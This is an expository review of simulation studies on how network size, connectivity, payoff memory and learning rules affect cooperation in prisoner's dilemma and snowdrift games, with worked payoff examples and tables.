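In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli let agents choose how much to cooperate. An agent that invests an amount I pays 0.7 × I and gives its partner 8 × (1 − e<sup>−I</sup>), so each extra unit of investment helps the partner less than the last. The 4,900 agents fill a square lattice, and each one copies the investment of the highest earner among its neighbours, with occasional small random changes. The table shows the average investment in the long run, and what each agent would earn per game if everyone invested that amount. A pair investing equally earns the most, 5.6 each, when both invest 2.4.

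| Neighbours | Average investment | Payoff per game |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.05 | 4.5 |
| 24 | about 1.05 | about 4.5 |
| 48 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 120 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Cooperation collapses as the number of neighbours per agent rises from 80 to 120. Larger lattices gave similar results, so the collapse depends on the number of neighbours rather than their share of the population. On a small lattice of 900 agents, however, random fluctuations could wipe out cooperation even with 80 neighbours.

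The benefit in this game is never more than about 11 times the cost, so the rule b/c > k predicts that cooperation fails with 12 or more neighbours. Cooperation persists with 80 neighbours because the game alone determines whom these agents copy, while the rule assumes weak selection, in which the game has only a small effect on copying.

The pattern of links matters as well. Ifti and colleagues ran the same game on random networks and on model social networks, in which agents introduce their acquaintances to each other, so an agent's neighbours are often linked. Cooperation disappeared above about 20 neighbours per agent in the random networks and about 150 in the social ones, regardless of network size. Under weak selection, however, the critical ratio for death–birth updating on regular networks does not depend on whether an agent's neighbours are linked.

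In *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, Szabó and Szolnoki (2008) found that cooperators on a square lattice did best with eight neighbours, less well with four, and died out with 24. The payoffs were T = 1.05, R = 1 and 0 for the others, and each agent compared itself with one random neighbour. They attribute the peak at eight to overlapping triangles. With eight neighbours, many of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, which never happens with four.

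The best number of neighbours also depends on noise. With 4 neighbours, cooperators tolerate the highest temptation, about 1.08, when there is a little noise, and almost none without it. With 8 or 24 neighbours, they tolerate the most when noise disappears.

Szabó and Szolnoki then made some agents less influential, so that neighbours copied them only a tenth as readily for the same payoffs. With 24 neighbours, a mixture of more and less influential agents restored cooperation, and the best mixture had a smaller share of influential agents than with four or eight neighbours. The neighbours of an influential agent soon behave as it does, so its payoff rises if it cooperates, because they help it, and falls if it defects, because they stop helping.

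### Hubs

In scale-free networks, hubs can act as influential agents because they have many links. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on such networks, and cooperation dominated across the full range of payoffs they studied.

Suppose a defector earns T = 1.5 against a cooperator, two cooperators earn R = 1 each, and the other payoffs are 0. If a hub has 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, it earns 25 by cooperating and 37.5 by defecting, while an agent with two neighbours earns at most 3. So both hubs are much more likely to be copied than to copy. Once each hub's neighbours have copied it, the cooperating hub earns 50 and the defecting hub earns nothing. If the two hubs are linked, the defecting one is now likely to copy the cooperating one, and its neighbours then copy it. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma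 game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows this in a simulation with T = 1.5. Cooperation rises sharply after about 16,000 rounds of updating, when the last defecting hub switches to cooperating.

The advantage comes from adding up payoffs over all games. If agents compare average payoffs per game instead, a cooperating hub scores at most 1, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours scores 1.5. Szolnoki and colleagues varied the weight of the sum and the average in each agent's score, and cooperation fell steadily as the average gained weight. With averages alone, cooperators almost died out above T = 1.2, much as they do on regular networks.

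Cooperators kept most of the hubs even when the sum had only a little weight. But the hubs then switched between cooperation and defection far more often, so they could not keep their followers. When only averages counted, copying reversed direction, and behaviour spread mostly from agents with few links to agents with many.

Whether summed or averaged payoffs are more realistic depends on what the payoffs represent, and both have drawbacks. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, point out that with sums, adding a constant to every payoff changes the result, although the dilemma stays the same. If every payoff rises by 1, a hub with 50 links gains 50 points and an agent with two links gains 2. Averages avoid this problem but may understate the importance of hubs. It also matters that a cooperator in these simulations loses nothing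 against a defector, whereas in the donation game a cooperating hub whose 50 neighbours all defect would score −50c.

Whether sparseness helps cooperation depends on whether agents add up their payoffs or average them. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), cooperators start out rare on scale-free networks with different average degrees. As the average degree rises, cooperation falls if agents add up their payoffs and rises if they average them. Cooperation is generally higher with summed payoffs, but the gap narrows as the average degree rises.

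The rule for copying also matters. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a reply to Santos and Pacheco, finds that the results depend strongly on the game's dynamics, so the scale-free structure may matter less than it first appeared. *Sparse cliques trump scale-free networks in coordination and competition* (Gianetto and Heydari, 2016) simulates agents with averaged payoffs whose next move depends on their partner's last one. Scale-free networks lowered cooperation, while networks of cliques (small groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else) were highly cooperative.

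### Groups that switch together

Cliques also help cooperation in a model where agents do not copy each other. In *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks* (Angus and Newton, 2020), 32 agents on a random network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. At each step, the simulation picks one agent or a connected group of up to five. The chosen agents all switch to the same behaviour if none of them would be worse off, assuming everyone else stays the same.

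A single agent always gains by defecting, so without groups there is no cooperation on any network. A group of defectors can gain by switching to cooperation. The paper's benchmark payoffs amount to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A member with k neighbours, m of them in the group, gains mb and pays kc, so it accepts the switch if

b/c ≥ k/m

For a pair of neighbours, m = 1 and the condition is almost the same as the rule b/c > k, although the agents do not copy each other. For three agents who are all linked to each other, m = 2, and with b/c = 3 each of them can have up to six neighbours.

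In a sparse network, a small group often contains a large share of its members' neighbours. Cooperation exceeded 70 per cent on sparse networks in some settings when group decisions were common, and it vanished on dense networks. In one run on a dense network, only three of the 32 agents cooperated noticeably often, between 10 and 30 per cent of the time.

This cooperation is unstable because an agent chosen alone will always go back to defecting, so the share of cooperators keeps rising and falling. When Angus and Newton turned off group decisions for 1,000 steps, cooperation quickly fell to zero, and it recovered when they turned group decisions back on. The model assumes that groups can make joint decisions and keep to them at the moment they change strategy, but it does not explain how that ability arises.

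### Fewer neighbours to observe

Zhao and colleagues kept the interaction network fixed and let the learning network change over time. Agents play the donation game with all their interaction neighbours and average their payoffs. They update by the death–birth rule under weak selection, but can copy only the neighbours they can currently see. After a set number of rounds, a new learning network replaces the old one.

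Zhao and colleagues built their networks from records of who met whom in an office building, a high school and a village. Two people play together if they met at least once during the recording. For the learning networks, they divided the recording into periods, from 2 to 24 hours for the office and from one to four days for the village, and in each period linked only people who met during it. In all three cases, the critical ratio was lower than when agents could always observe everyone they played with. Shorter periods, which give sparser learning networks, lowered it further. The result held when they shuffled the times of the meetings and when they switched links on at random, so it does not depend on the order in which people met.

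The records determine only the shape of the networks. The agents are simulated, so the results do not show how the people in the office or the village would have behaved.

Observing fewer neighbours did not by itself help cooperators in a test by Zhao and colleagues. They took a lattice of 25 agents with eight neighbours each and removed learning links evenly, so that every agent could observe six neighbours, or four. The critical ratio stayed at 20.44 in both cases. It fell only when some agents could observe more neighbours than others, and it fell further as this inequality grew, even when the average number of neighbours observed stayed the same.

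Their formula for the critical ratio extends the one that Allen and colleagues found for a single network:

(b/c)* = t<sub>LL</sub>/(t<sub>LLI</sub> − t<sub>I</sub>)

Each t is defined as before, but the steps can now follow different networks. For t<sub>LL</sub>, both steps are on the learning network. t<sub>LLI</sub> adds a third step on the interaction network, and t<sub>I</sub> has only one step, also on the interaction network. The interaction steps are needed because agents help each other along interaction links. If both networks are the same, this is the formula of Allen and colleagues.

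An approximation makes the role of inequality easier to see:

(b/c)* ≈ (t − 1)/((t + 1)R − 2)

Here t is the average time for which two agents behave differently, and R, which in this formula is not the reward, is what Zhao and colleagues call "reciprocity intensity". It measures how often an agent that receives help from a neighbour also copies that neighbour, and so returns the help. If every agent plays with k neighbours, R works out to

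R = (1 + m)/(2k)

where m is found by taking each learning link in both directions, dividing the number of neighbours observed by the agent at one end by the number observed by the agent at the other, and averaging the results. If everyone observes equally many neighbours, m is 1 and R is 1/k, whether that number is four, six or eight. This is why even thinning has no effect. With t = N − 1, its value when everyone is linked to everyone, the approximation becomes the finite-size rule of Taylor and colleagues.

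When 100 agents play with six neighbours each, the critical ratio is 6.68. Suppose some learning links are removed so that each remaining one joins an agent that observes six neighbours to an agent that observes two. The two ratios are then 3 and 1/3, so m is 1.67 and R rises from 0.167 to 0.222. If t stays the same, the critical ratio falls to about 4.8. An agent that observes only two neighbours copies each of them often, so it is likely to start helping a neighbour that helps it.

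Inequality has this effect only when it is limited to how many neighbours agents observe. If the interaction and learning networks are the same, unequal numbers of links raise the critical ratio under weak selection. The critical ratio was lowest when the agents with the fewest interaction partners observed the most neighbours. Zhao and colleagues' GenUINe algorithm generates such learning networks, and ordering the networks from highest to lowest R cut the critical ratio by nearly half in some cases.

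However, a very unequal learning network can split into disconnected pieces, and cooperation cannot spread between them. In simulations with a single fixed network of this kind, cooperators took over only part of the population. When the network changed over time, new links connected the pieces and cooperators could take over the whole population. If the network changed too quickly, most of the benefit disappeared, but the critical ratio did not rise above that of the fixed network.

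Zhao and colleagues also tested imitation updating, in which an agent's own payoff counts too. Under this rule, unequal observation still helps cooperation, and so does observing more neighbours on average.

In the model of Ifti and colleagues, by contrast, any large difference between the two networks destroys cooperation. Investment fell to zero when agents played with others up to two sites away and learned from those up to 1.4 sites away (the fraction means that some of the outer agents were included at random). It also collapsed when agents learned from a wider area than they played in. These agents copy only the highest earner, and selection is strong. Zhao and colleagues measure which behaviour is more likely to take over under weak selection, so both results can hold, but the finding that even thinning is harmless may not apply when payoffs strongly influence copying.

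### Programs that copy themselves

In all these models, the researcher decides how agents copy each other. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) allows copying to evolve as well. The population is 16,384 short computer programs that begin as random bytes. Two programs at a time share a block of memory and run together. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction. A program reproduces by overwriting its partner with its own code, which it can do only if it has evolved the instructions for copying.

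One instruction lets a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy is lost. This creates a prisoner's dilemma. A program that doesn't steal gives up 0.8 units for each unit it leaves with its partner, so the benefit is 1.25 times the cost. On a large network with four neighbours per agent, the rule b/c > k requires a ratio above 4.

Stealing still stayed rare, even though each program met random partners and could not remember earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues attribute this to programs' need for energy to reproduce. Stealing drains the pair's shared energy, and a thief can run out before it has finished copying itself. Programs that do not steal can save energy for later meetings and then run faster than their partners. In a separate test without mutation, programs that steal stayed below 20 per cent of the population.

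The loss of energy does not fully explain the results, because the proportion of thieves stayed between 17 and 21 per cent when Jha and colleagues varied the share of stolen energy that the thief keeps from 25 to 95 per cent. Timing matters in a simpler model of theirs, where agents either cooperate or defect and those with more energy get to reproduce. Defectors take over if reproduction depends on the energy agents have after the current game. Cooperators take over if it depends on the energy they had before the game, because cheating the current partner then brings no immediate advantage. Cooperators also take over if reproduction comes before the game, since each agent then plays against a copy of itself, much as cooperators in a cluster mostly meet other cooperators.

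In one variant, however, stealing of a fixed amount spread through much of the population, even with local interactions. This variant also let programs share energy and gave no free energy to those that already had plenty.

Jha and colleagues also let programs interact only with their four neighbours on a grid. Stealing was rare there too, and the programs that evolved were more complex. When some places provided much more energy than others, randomly mixed populations declined into simple programs with little energy, while those on the grid kept their energy and complexity.

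Local interaction also strengthened cooperation in a task that took several steps. Programs could earn energy by adding a fixed number to their own input, or by adding their own input to their partner's, which took more instructions. If both solved the joint task, each earned 6 units of reward, and if both solved the solo task, each earned 5. If only one solved the joint task, it earned 2 and its partner earned 7. Programs came to favour the joint task, even though an individual earned more from the solo task whatever its partner did. Programs on the grid solved the joint task significantly more often than those that met at random.

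## Remembered payoffs when agents copy each other

Most copying models rank agents by their payoff in the current round. A defector that has just reached a cluster of cooperators therefore ranks high, even if its neighbours soon copy it and leave it with nobody to exploit. The ranking can change if agents also count earlier payoffs.

### A fading record

Let π<sub>τ</sub> be the payoff an agent earned τ rounds ago, so that π<sub>0</sub> is the latest. An agent with a fading memory has the score

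π<sub>0</sub> + λπ<sub>1</sub> + λ²π<sub>2</sub> + λ³π<sub>3</sub> + …

The memory factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the latest payoff counts, and near 1 old payoffs count almost as much as new ones. If an agent earns the same amount every round, its score approaches 1/(1 − λ) times that amount, or ten times the amount at λ = 0.9. Some models divide the score by the sum of the weights (1 + λ + λ² + …), which gives a weighted average on the scale of a single round's payoff.

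Suppose two agents on a square lattice play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator had three cooperating neighbours for three rounds and has just lost one of them, so it earned 5, 5, 5 and 2. A neighbouring defector had nobody to exploit for two rounds, then one cooperator, and now two, so it earned 0, 0, 3 and 6. The last two columns of the table show the probability that the cooperator copies the defector under the rule of Hauert and Szabó, with K = 1.

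| λ | Cooperator's sum | Defector's sum | Copying probability (sums) | Copying probability (averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 14.2 | 8.7 | 0.004 | 0.17 |

The cooperator moves ahead once λ exceeds about 0.59. Dividing by the weights never changes which agent is ahead, but it shrinks the differences and makes copying less certain.

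Memory can also reverse a ranking in the defector's favour. If a defector earned 6 in each of three rounds and now has no cooperators left to exploit, its latest payoff is 0. A cooperator that earned 2 in each of those rounds and now earns 5 is ahead at λ = 0.5, by 6.8 to 5.3, but behind at λ = 0.9, by 9.9 to 14.6. Fading memory delays the effect of every change in an agent's payoff, so it helps cooperators only if the delay hurts defectors more.

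### The long-run earnings of clusters

Remembering past payoffs often helps cooperation on a lattice. In *Knowing the past improves cooperation in the future*, Danku, Perc and Szolnoki (2019) scored agents by the fading average of their payoffs on a square lattice with four neighbours each and little noise. They set R = 1 and P = 0, and varied T up to 2 and S down to −1. As λ rose from 0 to 0.95, cooperators survived in more games, including many with negative S, where a cooperator loses payoff when it meets a defector.

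One comparison, with T = 1.3 and S = −0.1, started with a round cluster of cooperators surrounded by defectors. At λ = 0.5 the cooperators died out. At λ = 0.9 they took over the whole lattice, although their initial cluster was smaller. The simulations ignored any payoff whose weight had fallen below 1 per cent, so agents counted 6 earlier rounds at λ = 0.5 and 43 at λ = 0.9.

Danku and colleagues then counted how often each type of agent converted the other. Memory greatly slowed the spread of defectors into clusters of cooperators but only mildly slowed the growth of those clusters. A defector at the edge of a cluster earns a lot for a short time, but its average payoff rises slowly. Defectors surrounded by other defectors keep earning little, so their averages fall. Agents that had recently switched to cooperation formed a layer between the long-standing cooperators and the defectors,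 and this layer moved outwards.

A second version replaced the average with a single old payoff. An agent's score was either its payoff from a fixed number of rounds earlier, with a certain probability, or its current payoff. With T = 1.3 and S = −0.4, a delay of one round led to full defection and a delay of three rounds to full cooperation. Cooperation was lower again at long delays because agents in this model then mostly use their current payoff. The probability of using the old payoff is set to fall with the delay, from 87 per cent at three rounds to 10 per cent at fifty.

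Brede (2013), in *Short Versus Long Term Benefits and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a similar explanation. When a defector appears at the edge of a cluster, the cooperators beside it still have good records from before it arrived, so it cannot convert them at once. Brede also used normalised scores, which rules out the explanation that adding up payoffs helps cooperators by making a few agents very rich. The more weight agents gave to the past, the more of them cooperated. When older payoffs counted slightly more than newer ones, cooperators could take over no matter how strong the dilemma was.

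In a further experiment, agents that copied a neighbour's behaviour also copied its way of weighing payoffs. The population split into cooperators, which came to give all remembered rounds about equal weight, and defectors, which mostly considered recent payoffs. When each remembered round carried a cost, defectors' memories shrank to nothing, while cooperators kept a memory whose length depended on the cost. Above a certain cost, the two types could no longer coexist. Long memory can therefore evolve along with cooperation, at least when its cost is low.

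### Slower switching

In the model of Danku and colleagues, an agent keeps its record when it changes its behaviour. A neighbour may therefore copy defection from an agent that earned most of its score by cooperating. *Effect of memory on the prisoner's dilemma game in a square lattice* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2008) gives each agent two records, one for payoffs from cooperating and one for those from defecting. An agent's score is its current payoff plus the record for its current behaviour, and both records fade by the factor λ each round.

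An agent that has just switched has little or no remembered payoff for its new behaviour. A cooperator deep inside a cluster has a large remembered payoff, so it rarely copies a new defector. Qin and colleagues measured how long agents kept the same behaviour, at temptation values where half of the population cooperated. Their fitted curve gives a typical time of about 4 rounds without memory, 20 at λ = 0.5 and 700 at λ = 0.9.

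Each of the 40,000 agents on the lattice played its four neighbours and itself, with R = 1 and S = P = 0. The highest temptation, T, at which any cooperators survived rose steadily with λ. The highest T at which cooperators eliminated all defectors rose until λ reached about 0.72, then fell back towards its value without memory. For λ above 0.72 and T between 1.75 and 1.8, more memory led to fewer cooperators.

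The fall can be explained by looking at two adjacent defectors surrounded by cooperators. Each has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T per round. A cooperator next to one of them earns 4, from its three cooperating neighbours and itself. Without memory, the pair survives if 3T is more than 4, that is, if T is above 4/3. With memory, a cooperator that has earned 4 for a long time has a score of 4/(1 − λ). A defector that has been in place for N earlier rounds has a score of 3T(1 − λ<sup>N+1</sup>)/(1 − λ). Defectors can then survive if

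T > 4 / (3(1 − λ<sup>N+1</sup>))

For a fixed N, a larger λ raises this threshold, which protects cooperators. But memory also makes defectors switch less often, so N rises too, and a defector that goes long enough without switching builds up a large remembered payoff.

| λ | Rounds a defector stays (N) | Threshold for T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 0.72 | 3.3 | 1.76 |
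| 0.9 | 27 | 1.41 |

The values of N come from the fitted switching times and two constants that Qin and colleagues chose to match the simulated thresholds. The formula therefore explains the shape of the curve but does not independently predict it.

Unlike Danku and colleagues, Qin and colleagues did not divide the score by the sum of the weights. Without this division, differences between long-lasting payoffs are ten times as large at λ = 0.9, which has the same effect on copying as reducing the noise K to a tenth. This probably matters little in their model, since they found that K had no conspicuous effect on either threshold.

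### Smoothing out chance

Averaging payoffs also makes them less dependent on luck, which can matter even without clusters. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) studies a well-mixed population of 100 agents that play repeated donation games in pairs and copy each other's strategies. Each strategy is a rule for responding to the partner's last move. For example, generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and, after a defection, cooperates with probability q.

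Suppose everyone uses generous tit-for-tat except one agent that always defects, and the games are long. The cooperators earn b − c in almost every round. The defector earns b in rounds where its partner forgives it and 0 in the others. If agents compare only their last payoffs, the defector's is higher with probability q, however large b is. If agents also almost always copy whoever has the higher payoff, cooperation is stable only if q is below 1/2.

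If agents compare average payoffs over all their games, the defector's score is qb, and cooperation is stable if q is below 1 − c/b. With b/c = 10, cooperators can forgive up to 90 per cent of defections. Remembering even two rounds helps. If b is more than 2c, the defector's average exceeds b − c only if its partner forgave it both times, which happens with probability q², so cooperation is stable if q is below about 0.71.

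In simulations where strategies could also mutate, the average share of cooperative moves was:

| Payoffs compared | b/c = 3 | b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last round only | 37% | 51% |
| Average over all games | 52% | 98% |

When agents remembered two payoffs, whether from the same partner or from different ones, cooperation came close to its level under full averages. Under weak selection, the difference between the two rules disappears because agents respond so little to any single payoff that luck averages out over many updates.

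A memory of two or three rounds is therefore enough to smooth out chance in this model. Agents needed longer records in the spatial simulations of Danku and colleagues, because a cluster's advantage over its attackers appears only over many rounds.

### Whose past counts, and on which network

In the models above, agents use the same kind of record for themselves and for the neighbour they might copy. Lotfi and Rodrigues (2022), in *On the effect of memory on the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, tested what happens when the records differ. They simulated 2,000 agents, with four neighbours each on average, in random networks, scale-free networks and a type in between. In one version, an agent compares its own latest payoff with a neighbour's average payoff over the last m rounds. In the other, it compares the two averages. The payoffs were R = 1, T above 1, P = 0 and S almost 0.

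When agents averaged only the neighbour's payoffs, longer memory increased cooperation on every type of network. When they averaged both their own and the neighbour's payoffs, it did so only at high temptations to defect, above about 1.5 on scale-free networks.

Lotfi and Rodrigues also varied whether agents with many links (hubs) were linked mainly to each other or to agents with few links. Without memory, cooperation on scale-free networks at high temptations was greater when hubs were linked mainly to agents with few links. Memory reduced the influence of these linking patterns, and scale-free networks with neither pattern reached the highest cooperation, with memories of 20 rounds.

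Danku and colleagues found the same qualitative benefit of memory on random graphs and on small-world networks, which are lattices with some long-range links. Qin and colleagues saw no clear change in the effect of memory when they added a moderate number of long-range links. The benefit in the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not seem to need a regular lattice. However, all of these spatial results come from simulations in which payoffs strongly influence copying, and none provides a general threshold comparable to b/c > k.

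*Memory versus spatial disorder in the support of cooperation* (Alonso-Sanz, 2009) compared memory with irregularities in the spatial structure as possible ways to support cooperation. Players could cooperate to any degree instead of choosing between two moves, and each remembered a summary of its past payoffs and moves.

### The snowdrift game

Copying on a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, but a fading memory of past payoffs can reverse this. In *A memory-based spatial evolutionary game*, Pi, Feng and Deng (2024) used the payoffs R = 1, T = 1 + r, S = 1 − r and P = 0. In a well-mixed population of copying agents, the share of cooperators would settle at 1 − r. On a lattice of 2,500 agents that copied each other and remembered up to M rounds, cooperation rose with both M and λ. With r = 0.3, long memories led to full cooperation, compared with 70 per cent in a well-mixed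 population. With r = 0.5 and M = 10, most agents defected at λ = 0.1 and most cooperated at λ = 0.9.

Part of this increase may come from stronger selection. Pi, Feng and Deng did not divide the score by the sum of the weights, which is 6.5 for M = 10 and λ = 0.9. Steady payoff differences therefore counted 6.5 times as much as they did without memory, while the noise stayed the same.

The benefit disappeared in another version, where agents switched at random between copying others and Q-learning from their own rewards, so that half were Q-learners at any time. With r = 0.3, increasing M or λ reduced cooperation. Pi, Feng and Deng conclude that memory helps copying agents and hinders learners. But the Q-learners received the remembered sum as their reward, so each update credited their latest move with payoffs from earlier moves. This may explain the result, which need not apply to learners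 that remember payoffs in other ways.

*Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2006) uses the same payoffs for agents that neither copy their neighbours nor store payoffs. After each round, an agent records the move that would have earned it more against its neighbours' moves in that round. It then cooperates with a probability equal to the share of cooperative moves among its last M records.

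An agent gets a higher payoff by cooperating when fewer than (1 − r)k of its k neighbours cooperate. With four neighbours and r between 0.25 and 0.5, this means cooperating when at most two neighbours do. The level of cooperation is therefore constant within each range of r and jumps between ranges. A longer memory changed the level within a range but not the values of r at which the jumps occur.

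| Network | Range of r | Effect of a longer record |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 4 neighbours | below 0.5 | less cooperation |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | below 0.125 | less until M = 23, then more |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | 0.125 to 0.25 | more cooperation |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | 0.25 to 0.5 | most cooperation at M = 5 |
| Scale-free, average degree 4 | 0.34 to 0.42 | less cooperation |
| Scale-free, average degree 4 | 0.42 to 0.49 | more cooperation |

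The results are symmetrical around r = 0.5, with cooperation and defection swapped. On the lattice with four neighbours, a longer record therefore raises cooperation when r is above 0.5.

When agents remembered only one round, the share of cooperators swung widely. Agents in a large block of defectors all find that cooperating would have given them a higher payoff, so they all cooperate in the next round, and then find that defecting would have been better. Remembering several rounds ended these swings. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that memory reliably steadies behaviour, but in their model it has no consistent effect on the level of cooperation.

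### Incomplete records

In *Oscillatory cooperation prevalence emerges from misperception* (2022), each agent on a square lattice keeps a separate record of each neighbour's payoffs over the last M rounds, but parts of these records may be inaccessible. The agent compares a neighbour's average payoff in the record with its own average, which it knows exactly. The resulting misperceptions can make the share of cooperators rise and fall over time.

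In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horváth, Kovarik and Mengel (2010) studied a prisoner's dilemma on a network that carries information as well as interactions. They found that limited memory of the past can help cooperators.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Uncovering cooperative behaviors with sparse historical behavior data in the spatial games*, study how well an observer can identify cooperators when some players hide their strategies. The observer tries to predict the hidden strategies from a small amount of past behaviour by measuring how similar the players' strategies are. The sparse data belong to the observer, so the study does not address whether agents with short records cooperate more.

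## Remembered payoffs when agents learn from their own rewards

When agents copy each other, memory of payoffs changes whom they copy. Agents that learn from their own rewards copy nobody, so their remembered payoffs alone determine what they do next. Memory can therefore sustain cooperation without relying on clusters, and interacting with few others can become a disadvantage.

### The learning rate as a memory

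The simplest reward learner keeps a running value for each action and moves the value of the one it has just used a fraction α of the way towards the payoff. After z further uses of that action, a reward's weight in the value is

α(1 − α)<sup>z</sup>

| α | Weight of the newest reward | Weight after seven further uses | Uses until the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.93% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.8% | about 7 |
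| 0.5 | 50% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | none: only the last reward counts |

Suppose an action has always earned 1 and then starts to earn 0. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, its learned value is still 0.9 after one such payoff and 0.48 after seven. With α = 1, it drops to 0 after the first 0.

This memory fades only when the agent uses the action again. An agent that prefers to cooperate and explores at a rate of ε = 0.01 tries defecting only about once in 200 rounds. With α = 0.1, a reward from cooperating loses half its weight in about seven rounds, while a reward from defecting takes about 1,300. So a reward learner can have an up-to-date value for the action it usually takes and a very old one for the other. In most of the copying models with fading payoffs, by contrast, every old payoff loses weight each round.

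### A large group that cooperates in bursts

Di and colleagues built a population of 10,000 such learners, with R = 1, P = 0, T above 1 and S zero or negative. A round has three steps:

1. Each agent plays its current action against n randomly chosen others and averages the payoffs.
2. It updates its value for that action with this average and leaves its other value unchanged.
3. For the next round, it chooses the action with the higher value, unless it explores (ε is typically 1 to 5 per cent).

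All agents update at the same time. At the start half of them cooperate, and all values are 0.

In the main simulations, every agent plays every other agent. If x is the share of cooperators and S = 0, a cooperator earns x and a defector earns Tx, which is always more. Agents that copied others would all end up defecting, but these learners cooperated at a high average rate, even for some payoffs with S below 0. The share of cooperators rose and fell in cycles. Di and colleagues examined one cycle that ran from round 3,019 to round 3,136.

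Cooperation emerged in a single jump, to 72 per cent. Just before it, each agent's values for cooperating and defecting were close to zero and nearly equal, so the sudden high payoffs reinforced whichever action the agent happened to be taking. For example, with T = 1.5, S = 0, α = 0.1 and both values at 0.05, a cooperating agent earns 0.72, and its value for cooperating rises to 0.12 after one round and 0.64 after twenty. A defecting agent earns 1.08 and becomes a committed defector.

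A stable period follows. Cooperators would earn more by defecting, but they rarely try it, so the value they assign to defecting stays low. Each trial raises that value a little, and the first raises it from 0.05 to 0.15. If the share of cooperators stayed at 72 per cent, an agent would need ten trials before defecting looked better than cooperating.

The agents with the smallest gap between their two values switch to defecting first. Their defection lowers everyone's payoff, which lowers the value of cooperating for the remaining cooperators, so more of them switch. The share of cooperators falls slowly and then collapses.

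Defection now loses its remembered advantage. Suppose the share has fallen to 10 per cent and an agent values cooperating at 0.70 and defecting at 0.72. It defects and earns only 0.15, which lowers its value for defecting to 0.66. It therefore cooperates next and earns 0.10, which lowers its value for cooperating to 0.64, so it defects again. Defecting still earns 1.5 times as much as cooperating in any single round, but the agent takes only one action per round. It therefore compares a value just lowered by a poor payoff with an older, higher value for the other action.

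In this disordered period, agents alternate between the two actions while both values fall towards zero. Brief bursts of cooperation appear and collapse. Eventually, so many agents switch from defecting to cooperating in the same round that payoffs jump, and a new cycle begins. At the start of the disorder, the gap between an agent's two values averaged 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The mean and standard deviation were both close to zero when cooperation returned.

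### Too few opponents

Di and colleagues then varied n, the number of opponents per round. Cooperation almost disappeared below a threshold, and the cycles returned above it. Sparse contact hurts cooperation here even with random partners and no network. For copying agents in a large population with random partners, the number of games each agent plays makes little difference.

Di and colleagues explain the threshold by how much an agent can infer about the group from its payoff. With S = 0, the average payoff depends only on the agent's own action and the share of cooperators among its opponents. If half the population cooperates, this share has a standard deviation of 0.25 with four opponents and 0.05 with a hundred. An agent that plays everyone can infer the whole group's level of cooperation from its payoff. In the simulations, payoffs were uncorrelated with the group's cooperation below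 the threshold, and the correlation grew steadily with n above it.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Larger samples improve accuracy gradually, which does not by itself produce a sharp threshold. Below the threshold, the share of cooperators also hardly varies because almost everyone defects, so a weak correlation there may result from the collapse rather than cause it. Another possible reason is that agents who play few opponents have different histories by chance, which makes it less likely that many will switch to cooperation in the same round.

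A small α might compensate for small samples, since the running value averages over many rounds. Di and colleagues did not vary α, so their results do not show whether a longer memory lowers the threshold.

### Gaps between the equations and the simulation

Di and colleagues also wrote equations for an average cooperator, with S = 0, so cooperating among defectors brings no loss. If S were negative, it would bring a loss, and the remembered value of cooperating could fall below zero. Defecting never yields a negative payoff, so an agent in that position would stop alternating and cooperate only when exploring. The simulations also show high cooperation for some negative values of S, so the population must be able to recover before most agents reach that point, but the equations cannot explain how.

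The equations match the simulated cycle well until the end of the disordered period, when they predict that cooperators die out. In the simulation, cooperation returns. The prediction follows from averaging. If an agent uses each action half the time, the difference between its two values is a weighted sum of past payoff differences. Each payoff difference is (1 − T)x, which is negative, so on average defecting has the higher value and x keeps falling.

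The equation for x is also a version of the replicator equation, which describes copying. Under this equation, cooperators cannot return once they are gone, whereas learners that explore always produce a few.

Di and colleagues attribute the recovery to synchronised switching, which an equation for an average agent cannot represent. In their simulation, agents with similar values tend to switch together because all agents update at once and, when everyone plays everyone, agents that make the same choice receive the same payoff. The synchronised switching that restarts cooperation might become rare if agents updated at different times, but Di and colleagues tested only synchronous updating.

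### What happens when agents update at different times

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) provides the closest test, simulating two firms that set prices by Q-learning. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma because the firms earn more if both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. Each firm updates its price at random times. Whenever one does, the other updates at the same moment with probability q, so q = 1 means full synchrony and q = 0 means independent timing.

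Some of Conjeaud and colleagues' learners had no states, like those of Di and colleagues. These learners reached prices above the competitive level when fully synchronized, but not when q was low. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that independent timing prevents firms from arriving at high prices together. Learners that could see the rival's current price kept prices high at every level of synchrony because they could respond to a price cut. Learners that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update needed a high q to keep prices high.

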